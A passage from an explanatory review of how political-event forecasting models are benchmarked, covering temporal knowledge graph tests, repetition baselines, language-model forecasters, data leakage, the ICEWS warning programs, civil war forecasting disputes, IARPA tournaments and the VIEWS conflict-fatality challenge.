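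One difference was that some papers used a static filter, which removes every candidate for which the fact was true on any date. In the example, Arvia consulted Corda in January, so a static filter removes Corda as well. Dorland moves up to first place, and the MRR rises from 0.75 to 1 even though the model wrongly ranked Corda above Dorland. The static filter therefore favors models that repeat old facts. CyGNet, a model built to copy facts from the past (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from History*), came first on all five of the study's data sets with the static filter and on none with the time-aware one.

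Several papers also compared single-step scores with multi-step scores. In the single-step setting, the model receives the true events of each test day before it forecasts the next. In the multi-step setting, it forecasts the whole test period without new data. TLogic, a model that learns rules such as "a threat often follows an accusation", had an MRR of 29.6 on ICEWS18 in the single-step setting and 24.0 in the multi-step setting. That 5.6-point gap is larger than most gaps between rival models.

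ICEWS14 existed in three versions, with between 63,685 and 323,895 training facts. The largest version had no validation set, so researchers who used it chose their models' settings on the test set. Some models also made forecasts without data from the period between the training and test sets, so on ICEWS14 their latest data was a month older than that of other models.

When Gastinger and colleagues tested the models under common settings, RE-Net, a recurrent neural network, beat CyGNet on ICEWS14, ICEWS18 and GDELT. The CyGNet paper had reported the opposite on all three. Gastinger and colleagues could run each model only once, because some took days or weeks on GDELT, so small differences in their tables may be due to chance.

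### A rule that repeats the past

The 2024 study added a baseline that has no training phase. It scores each candidate by how often and how recently the same fact held before:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{k} 2^{-\lambda(t-k)}.$$

The sum covers every earlier step $k$ in which the sender did the same thing to candidate $o$, and $\lambda$ sets how fast old events lose weight. Suppose Arvia consulted Belmar on days 1, 2 and 3 and Corda on day 9, and the task is to predict whom Arvia consults on day 10. If $\lambda$ is 0, Belmar scores 3 and Corda scores 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, Belmar scores 0.014 and Corda scores 0.5. The researchers chose $\lambda$ separately for each action type on the validation data, and broke ties by how often a candidate receives that action from any sender.

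This rule had an MRR of 24.5 on GDELT, compared with 21.7 for the best published model. On the ICEWS extracts it did worse than most of the models, scoring 37.2 on ICEWS14, where the best model scored 47.4, and 28.7 on ICEWS18, where the best scored 33.7. Repetition is more useful on GDELT partly because more of its test facts had occurred before. GDELT's 15-minute time steps probably help too, since a story in the news at noon is usually still there at 12:15.

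Two neural networks, RE-GCN and CEN, scored higher than the rule on average but lower on official visits in ICEWS14.

*Strikingness-Aware Evaluation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Huang, Zhang and Wei, 2026) tries to separate routine facts from surprising ones, and gives surprising facts up to 11 times the weight of routine ones. It estimates how strongly past events pointed to each test fact and compares that with the estimates for similar facts that have a different actor or action. On its scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more surprising, France consulting Germany scores 0.005 and Malaysia signing an agreement with Hong Kong scores 0.682. The table compares the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the repetition rule with that of LogCL, the strongest single model in the paper's tests.

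| Extract | Repetition, all facts equal | LogCL, all facts equal | Repetition, surprising facts weighted | LogCL, surprising facts weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 37.1 | **48.8** | 19.5 | **38.2** |
| ICEWS18 | 28.7 | **35.4** | 16.0 | **28.4** |
| ICEWS05-15 | 44.4 | **57.0** | 26.7 | **45.4** |
| GDELT | **24.4** | 23.7 | 16.5 | **19.5** |

The repetition rule still beats LogCL on GDELT when the weights are equal, but LogCL wins everywhere with the new weights. The new weights favor this outcome by design, because they are low for exactly the facts that repetition predicts well. When six graduate students in artificial intelligence judged which of two events was more striking, their choices mostly matched the method's, but a diplomat might judge differently.

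The weighting is more useful for judging progress among the learned models. Huang and colleagues combined LogCL with a model that follows chains of past events. On ICEWS14, this raised the ordinary MRR by 2.5 points but the weighted MRR by only 0.5, so most of the gain came from routine facts.

### Newer collections

*TGB 2.0* (Gastinger, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the small extracts with much longer records and added a public leaderboard. Its ICEWS data set covers 1995 to 2022 and has 15.5 million facts about 87,856 actors. Another, built from POLECAT, has 1.8 million facts from 2018 to 2022. The last 15% of the facts in each data set form the test set.

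| Method | ICEWS, 1995–2022: test MRR | POLECAT, 2018–2022: test MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition rule | **21.1** | 19.8 |
| TLogic | 18.6 | **22.8** |
| CEN | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| RE-GCN | 18.2 | 17.5 |

The repetition rule scored highest in the test on the full ICEWS record, although more complex models had beaten it on the one-year extracts. In the validation period just before the test, TLogic scored 28.7 and the repetition rule scored 27.0. Every method scored lower in the test period, and TLogic's score fell the most, so choosing the model with the best validation score would not have selected the best one for the test period.

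*TKGB* questions the ranking score. In ICEWS14, 43.1% of the test questions concern a sender and action with at most ten past receivers. When the right answer is one of those receivers, a model can get full marks for hits at 10 by listing them all. TLogic's hits at 10 was 98.1% on such questions and 46.0% on the rest. A rule that counts past pairings and ignores dates reached 81.2% of the best models' average across existing benchmarks.

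Zhang and colleagues built nine new data sets from GDELT, covering politics, finance and medicine by day, month and year, and made some of the questions harder. In one task the model receives only the sender and must list both actions and receivers. If asked what Arvia will do on 3 March and to whom, it might have to choose among several million combinations. Many models that do well on the ordinary test found almost none of the correct combinations in their first 100 predictions.

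### A factor model that answers yes or no

Mirtaheri, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2019) used a count model to forecast whether an event would happen at all. In *Tensor-based Method for Temporal Geopolitical Event Forecasting*, they fitted the Bayesian Poisson tensor factorization of Schein and colleagues to ICEWS counts from 2012 to October 2017. To forecast, they added a small autoregressive model that learned to predict each step's component activities from those of the preceding steps, and used it to extend the series one step at a time. They combined the predicted activities with the other factors to get an expected count $m$ for every entry.

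They converted this into the probability of at least one event:

$$P(y > 0) = 1 - e^{-m}.$$

An expected count of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of at least one event, and an expected count of 2 gives 86%. The formula assumes a Poisson distribution, so it overstates the chance for pairs whose events come in bursts, such as the earlier pair that averages two events a month but has events in only 13% of months.

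That error didn't affect the published scores, because the study used the area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on the order of the forecasts. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with an event above a randomly chosen pair without one. Over four test weeks, the tensor method had a higher AUC than three neural networks for fighting, diplomatic cooperation and consultation, but RE-Net did better for reduced relations.

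The tensor method had one advantage in the comparison, because it learned from almost six years of data and RE-Net learned from one year. The comparison also did not include a repetition rule. Half of the test pairs had an event, which makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be in practice. In the study's weekly samples, fighting occurred in only 3.3% of cases, even among pairs that had fought at some time. If a model caught 80% of the weeks with fighting and raised a false alarm in 20% of the others, 80% of its warnings would be correct in a balanced test, but only 12% would be correct at a frequency of 3.3%.

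### Language models as forecasters

Language models can be used for the ranking test without training on the data. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (2023) put past ICEWS facts into the prompt and had the model complete the next one. Huang and colleagues measured this method's hits at 1 on ICEWS14 as 32.4%, compared with 29.7% for the repetition rule and 37.8% for LogCL. GenTKG, a later language-model method, reached 37.0%. Weighting the surprising facts more heavily cut both language-model scores by about half, nearly as much as it cut the repetition rule's score. The two methods seem to rely mostly on copying frequent answers from the facts they are given.

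*MIRAI* lets language models write code to search a database of earlier GDELT events and news articles. Each question names two countries and a date in November 2023, and the model must list every type of action that one country took toward the other that day. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of correct actions that were listed, and reaches 100 only if the list is perfect.

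| What GPT-3.5 could use | F1 for detailed action types |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with step-by-step reasoning | 10.5 |
| News articles only | 5.4 |
| Past events only | 26.9 |
| Past events and news articles | **29.6** |

Almost all of the improvement came from the past events. News articles on their own made the forecasts worse, perhaps because long texts distracted the model. The score of 29.6 is attributed to GPT-4o in the paper's introduction but to GPT-3.5 in the description of the experiment. On a smaller set of 100 questions, GPT-4o scored 32.8. Scores fell as the forecast date moved from one day to 90 days before the event.

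All the models did best on verbal cooperation and material conflict, which tend to recur between the same countries, and worse on rarer steps such as signing an agreement. *MIRAI*'s main comparison does not include a baseline that lists each pair's most common recent actions, so it is unclear how much better the models' forecasts were than the record they searched would give on its own. Its questions also cover only events with at least 100 mentions in a day, so the test provides little evidence about countries whose interactions are rarely in the news.

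*MIRAI* reports that a small model, Mistral-7B, could reach 33.9 if it answered each question ten times and the researchers kept the best answer. That isn't a forecasting score, because nobody can identify the best answer until the events have happened.

### Answers in the training data

A language model trained on text from 2015 or later may have read about the events of December 2014, so it could answer an ICEWS14 question correctly from memory even if the prompt contains only earlier facts.

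*MIRAI* tested some of its models, but not all, on events later than their training data. The test month was November 2023. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo's ran to December 2023. GPT-4 Turbo's best F1 was 30.0, between GPT-3.5's 27.9 and GPT-4o's 32.8, so having the test month in its training data gave it no visible advantage, although the models differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Models released since then were probably trained on data from November 2023, so the published questions are a poor test of current systems.

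Older kinds of model can also benefit from leaks if the test hides facts at random dates instead of at the end. Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Temporal Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Learn or Memorize Shortcuts?*, found such leaks in ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15 on the task of filling in missing facts, and matched the best results with a simple set of rules. CAMEO codes each visit twice, which would cause leaks of this kind. If the training data show that Belmar hosted Arvia on 3 March, a model can easily guess the hidden fact that Arvia visited Belmar that day.

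The safest remedy is to test on events that happened after the models were trained. Zhang and colleagues did this with GDELT events from 28 August to 27 September 2026, without retraining the models. The table shows the share of actual facts that each method listed in its first 100 guesses when given only the sender, averaged over the six daily and monthly data sets.

| Method | Original test period | August–September 2026 |
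|---|---|---|
| G2S, uses a language model | 29.3% | **22.1%** |
| INFER, uses learned rules | **33.4%** | 19.4% |
| ExE-LLM, uses a language model | 23.5% | 14.0% |
| Counting past pairings | 4.2% | 3.1% |

INFER's score fell by about as large a proportion as ExE-LLM's, and the counting rule's score fell too, so losing access to leaked answers can't explain the whole drop. The new month was probably harder to predict for every method, since the models had learned from older events. G2S's score fell the least among the three learned methods, which moved it into first place.

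*Beyond Known Facts* (2026) generates temporal facts that the tested models can't have seen. This prevents leaks but doesn't test whether a model can predict what real governments do. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lets researchers rebuild the test for any forecast date. Its questions don't come from GDELT or ICEWS, and its best agents matched the consensus of prediction markets when they could search for information.

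A test built from GDELT or POLECAT could be renewed in the same way. But a single month of events, like the one in *TKGB*, can still give a misleading ranking if one crisis dominates the news.

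## Warning systems, tournaments and forecasts of real outcomes

In the tests described so far, models predict entries in GDELT or ICEWS. Governments care more about rebellions, coups and deaths in battle, and several programs have used event counts to forecast those. In real-time forecasting, unlike in a benchmark, the latest data also arrive late, and their compilers may still correct them after the forecast.

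### The ICEWS forecasts

DARPA budgeted $40 million for ICEWS from 2007 to 2011, according to slides from Schrodt's firm, Parus Analytics. The goal was to forecast political instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with an accuracy of 70% to 80%. In the first phase, which Sean O'Brien, who led the program at DARPA, described in 2010, several contractors competed to predict the same outcomes from historical data. The winning team, from Lockheed Martin, combined six modeling systems, including logistic regressions and simulations of political factions. It met targets DARPA had set beforehand for accuracy, precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of crises the model catches). Lockheed Martin later advertised an overall accuracy of more than 80%.

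The system predicted five outcomes, which the program called events of interest: rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis. The *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, lists whether each one occurred in each country and month. The program compiled this data set partly from machine-coded events, so it wasn't fully independent of the predictors. A month of false reports about riots could therefore affect both the forecast and the outcome used to check it.

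*Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes models from a later phase, which made monthly forecasts, three months ahead, for 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. The rebellion model uses counts of the demands, rejections and threats that a government and its opposition direct at each other. These counts had the largest effect on the forecast in countries that excluded one or two ethnic groups from power, and almost none in countries that excluded no group.

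The next table gives their results on data not used to fit the models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a crisis and 0 otherwise. If crises occur in a share $b$ of the months, forecasting $b$ every time scores $b(1-b)$. The last column, calculated from this formula, shows how common each crisis must have been for the model to beat that constant forecast.

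| Outcome | AUC | Brier score | Crisis frequency needed to beat a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 | 8.8% |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 | 6.4% |
| Ethnic violence | 0.92 | 0.07 | 7.6% |
| Domestic crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 | 6.4% |
| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.1% |

The AUC values are very high, but they don't show that the models predicted new crises. Insurgencies last for years, and the insurgency model gives each country its own baseline risk. If six of the 29 countries had an insurgency in every month and the others never did, a model that used only the countries' names would have an AUC of 1.

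Ward and colleagues also worried that repeatedly adjusting a model to do well on one test set would overfit it to that set. They therefore tested the insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using data that became available only after they had built it. The model estimated the highest risks for the Philippines and India, which both had insurgencies. It also estimated high risks for Bangladesh, Laos, Indonesia and Nepal, none of which had one by the project's own coding. Ward and colleagues count only Nepal as a false alarm because the other three had some insurgent events, which is a more lenient standard than the one used for the table.

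They found one miss, Cambodia, where the data contained a single insurgent event in February 2011. They suspect this was actually a border clash with Thai troops, so the error may be in the event data.

Public accounts of ICEWS rely on single cases. *WIRED* criticized the system in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, but Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) points out that it covered only Asia at the time. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, a trade article, reports a success: analysts warned of a possible domestic crisis in Paraguay three months before its parliament removed the president in June 2012. To judge that success, a reader would need to know how many other countries were the subject of the same warning but had no crisis.

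### What 80% accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are right, including forecasts that nothing will happen. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* covers 25 countries, with crises in about 6% of the half-month periods, so never predicting a crisis would have been about 94% accurate. The paper's model was usually more than 90% accurate, but the researchers judged its precision and recall too low for practical use.

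The table compares three invented forecasters over 1,000 periods with 60 crises.

| Forecaster | Crises caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | **94%** | No warnings |
| Catches 80% of crises, false alarms in 20% of quiet periods | 48 | 188 | 80% | 20% |
| Catches 50% of crises, false alarms in 5% of quiet periods | 30 | 47 | 92.3% | 39% |

The forecaster who never warns has the highest accuracy but is useless. Which of the other two is better depends on how harmful a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm. Accepting 141 extra false alarms to catch 18 more crises may be reasonable if a warning only prompts an analyst to read more about a country, but probably not if it triggers an evacuation.

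*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used a well-known model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, based on factors such as income and population, to forecast the years 2000 to 2009. With a warning threshold of 10%, the model predicted 15 of the 33 outbreaks and raised 256 false alarms, so only 5.5% of its warnings were right. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 97.5% for never issuing a warning.

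The model's Brier score of 0.029 looks excellent, but forecasting a zero probability of war everywhere would have scored about 0.025, which is better.

Part of this failure comes from how Ward and colleagues turned the model into forecasts. They accumulated each country's risk from year to year until a war broke out. A country with a constant 2% annual risk has an accumulated risk of 9.6% after five years and 11.4% after six, so it crosses the threshold even though its annual risk hasn't changed. Fearon and Laitin had also built their model to explain wars, not to forecast them.

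"Accuracy" can also refer to AUC. According to later slides from Parus Analytics, the Political Instability Task Force, a US government group that has modeled state failure since 1995, makes two-year forecasts with roughly 80% accuracy, but that figure is an AUC. It can't be compared directly with ordinary accuracy, since the Fearon–Laitin model had an accuracy of 79% but an AUC of only 0.65.

### Event counts as predictors of civil war

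Ward and colleagues then built their own model, adding machine-coded events to the slow-moving factors. They fitted it to monthly data from 1997 to 2011 and took the outcome from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose researchers code conflicts by hand. Events between a government and its opposition in one month predicted civil conflict in the next. Violent events and protests had about twice the effect of demands and threats.

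Much of that effect may be persistence, because the violent events include fighting, and a country where government troops fight rebels in May will usually still have a civil conflict in June. A forecaster who wants warning of new wars needs a model tested only on outbreaks.

Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis used ICEWS events to forecast outbreaks of civil war in *Forecasting Civil Wars* (2020). They compared a small set of predictors drawn from theories of how conflicts escalate with larger sets not based on theory, and with structural factors such as income. They concluded that the escalation model forecast outbreaks best over short periods.

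Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward disputed this in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (2021). They traced the result to how Blair and Sambanis calculated the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of outbreaks caught against the false alarm rate as the warning threshold falls. With few outbreaks, the curve rises in large steps, which Blair and Sambanis had smoothed. Without the smoothing, several of the models without a theory did better than the escalation model.

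Smoothing can change which model wins, as in this invented example. Suppose the risk scores for quiet months follow a standard normal distribution, and there are four outbreaks. Model A scores three outbreaks at 3 and the fourth at −1. Model B scores all four at 0.85.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC from the actual scores | 0.79 | **0.80** |
| AUC if outbreak scores also follow a normal distribution | **0.81** | 0.80 |

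The smooth curve spreads model A's one bad miss over a bell-shaped distribution, which reduces the miss's effect on the model's score. Blair and Sambanis replied that the choice of curve is a matter of judgment, and that their model matched or beat the others on various other measures. The unsmoothed curve seems the safer default, because it makes no assumption about outbreaks that didn't happen. But if the choice of curve can reverse the ranking, the test contains too few outbreaks to show whether theory helps.

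### Forecasting a conflict as it unfolds

Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt's 2011 article, *Real time, time series forecasting of inter- and intra-state political conflict*, forecasts the event series itself for a single conflict. It uses CAMEO-coded events to forecast material conflict between Israelis and Palestinians for 2010 in close to real time.

They combined a Markov-switching model with a vector autoregression whose priors keep its many coefficients from taking extreme values. The Markov-switching model lets the conflict move between a few states, such as relative calm and open fighting, each with its own coefficients. A threat may bring a verbal reply in the calm state and rocket fire in the violent one, and a single set of coefficients would average the two responses.

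The framework can also produce forecasts that assume a particular policy. A researcher can fix the future path of one series, for instance by assuming that Israel halves its military actions for three months, and calculate the model's forecast of Palestinian actions. The accuracy of this forecast depends on the assumption that the two sides would react to a deliberate change of policy as they reacted to ordinary changes in the past.

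In *Evaluating Forecasts of Political Conflict Dynamics* (2014), the same three researchers advised forecasters not to rely on root-mean-square error. When a conflict switches between states, that measure rewards forecasting an average value that is unlikely to occur. They recommended scoring the whole forecast distribution with tools such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and checking its calibration and sharpness (how narrow it is).

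### Forecasting tournaments

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has funded several contests in forecasting world events. Its Open Source Indicators program ran from April 2012 to April 2015 and tested automatic forecasts of civil unrest, elections and disease outbreaks in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa. According to IARPA, forecasts of unrest came on average eight days before the first news report. Organizers often announce protests in advance, so part of that lead probably came from finding the announcements.

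In another tournament, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political events over several years. Those with the best scores, who became known as superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year instead of falling back to the average. According to the Parus Analytics slides, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the ICEWS and Political Instability Task Force models. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers answered questions about particular events while the models rated the risk of instability in whole countries.

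IARPA later tried to test people and machines on similar questions. Its Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge offered prizes for forecasting methods and ran alongside the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a research program that used largely the same questions. The second Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge had more than 300 questions over nine months, according to its host, HeroX. One sample question was how many missile tests North Korea would conduct in August 2019. Each question had a fixed set of answers and rules for deciding which was right.

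A question like that calls for a count forecast, and a small correction to the data can change the forecast's score substantially. Suppose the possible answers are 0, 1–2, 3–4 and 5 or more tests, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The multi-category Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all the answers, and lower is better.

| Recorded tests | Correct answer | Calculation | Brier score |
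|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–2 | 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3–4 | 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.01 | 1.02 |

If officials confirm a third test after the question has closed, the forecaster's score depends on whether the organizers use the first count or the corrected one. The organizers need to choose before forecasting begins. Using the first count lets them announce results quickly, but it rewards forecasters for predicting which events the data will miss.

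Questions based on event databases need the same rule. The answer to a question about how many clashes GDELT records in a month could change a year later, because GDELT can add old events from new articles. A question about ICEWS counts that closed in late 2019 could have gone unanswered for months, because public updates stopped until May 2020.

### The VIEWS challenge

The early-warning project VIEWS runs a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict. Researchers at the Uppsala program compile the death counts by hand, so the contest tests forecasts of counts on data with fewer duplicates and false records than GDELT. The data still depend on news reports and miss some violence.

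*United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first contest, in which entrants forecast the change in deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change on common measures. The best individual entries were complex models, but they still missed outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

The organizers concluded that they should not ask forecasters for a single number. Hegre and colleagues point out that a place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths, and otherwise none, has a mean of 1.2 deaths. A place certain to have one or two deaths can have the same mean, and a warning system needs to distinguish between the two.

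The 2023/24 challenge therefore asked for a distribution, given as up to 1,000 simulated counts per month. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, which covered countries worldwide, map cells about 55 kilometers wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. Some entries did little more than turn a country's recent history into a distribution. Others used neural networks, or topics that a program had extracted from more than six million newspaper articles. If a team sent a single number instead of a distribution, the organizers put a Poisson distribution around it, although they expected this to understate the uncertainty.

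The main test covered July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future when teams made their forecasts. Entrants had data only up to April 2024, so even the first forecast looked three months ahead. The organizers planned to score that year against provisional death counts because final counts take longer to compile, and later corrections could change the order of closely ranked entries. A committee that included Schrodt and officials from the United Nations and the German foreign ministry was to judge the entries, giving about equal weight to the main test and to tests on 2018 to 2023.

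Simple benchmarks did well in those earlier years. The baseline built from a country's last 12 monthly values had the best average CRPS of the organizers' country-level baselines. But recent history is a poor guide in a year when large wars begin or suddenly change. In 2022 that baseline scored 124.0, worse than forecasting zero deaths everywhere (121.0) or giving every country the same distribution drawn from world history (120.3).

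A few wars also determine most of the average score. Nine of the zero forecast's ten largest errors came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a new neural network against VIEWS, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, more than five times as many as in Sudan. Forecasting zero for Ukraine alone would add roughly 25 points to the average CRPS across about 190 countries, which is half of the best baseline's average for 2018 to 2023.

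Mittermaier and colleagues used learned models that beat these baselines on the map cells with few exceptions, though by the small margins described earlier. They note that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt there, partly because past violence is the most useful predictor and often the only detailed one.

### Blurred maps and cautious totals

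*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of this reliance on the past from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, and its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. ShapeFinder, a model that finds earlier sequences of deaths similar to the recent one and averages what followed them, forecast more than seven deaths in 8 cells. The actual number of such cells was 7.

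This is one example from a paper on the rival approach, and counting cells this way can mislead. Suppose each of 19 cells has a 40% chance of 20 deaths and otherwise has none. The mean is 8 in every cell, so a map of means shows all 19 cells above seven, although on average only seven or eight will have any deaths. A forecaster who can't tell which cells those will be should produce a blurred map. ShapeFinder's sharper map is better only if it also puts the deaths in the right cells.

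VIEWS's country-level forecasts are similarly cautious. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute that helps run VIEWS, published these forecasts for 2026 alongside the deaths recorded in 2025 up to that point.

| Conflict | Recorded in 2025, about ten months | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine and Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

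All three full-year forecasts are well below the toll of the preceding ten months. PRIO attributes part of the fall in Gaza to the ceasefire of October 2025, and adds that the model allows for the possibility of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza ending. If a war has an even chance of ending at once or killing another 60,000 people, the mean forecast is 30,000 deaths, which neither outcome would produce. An aid agency that planned for 30,000 would be badly prepared for either outcome.
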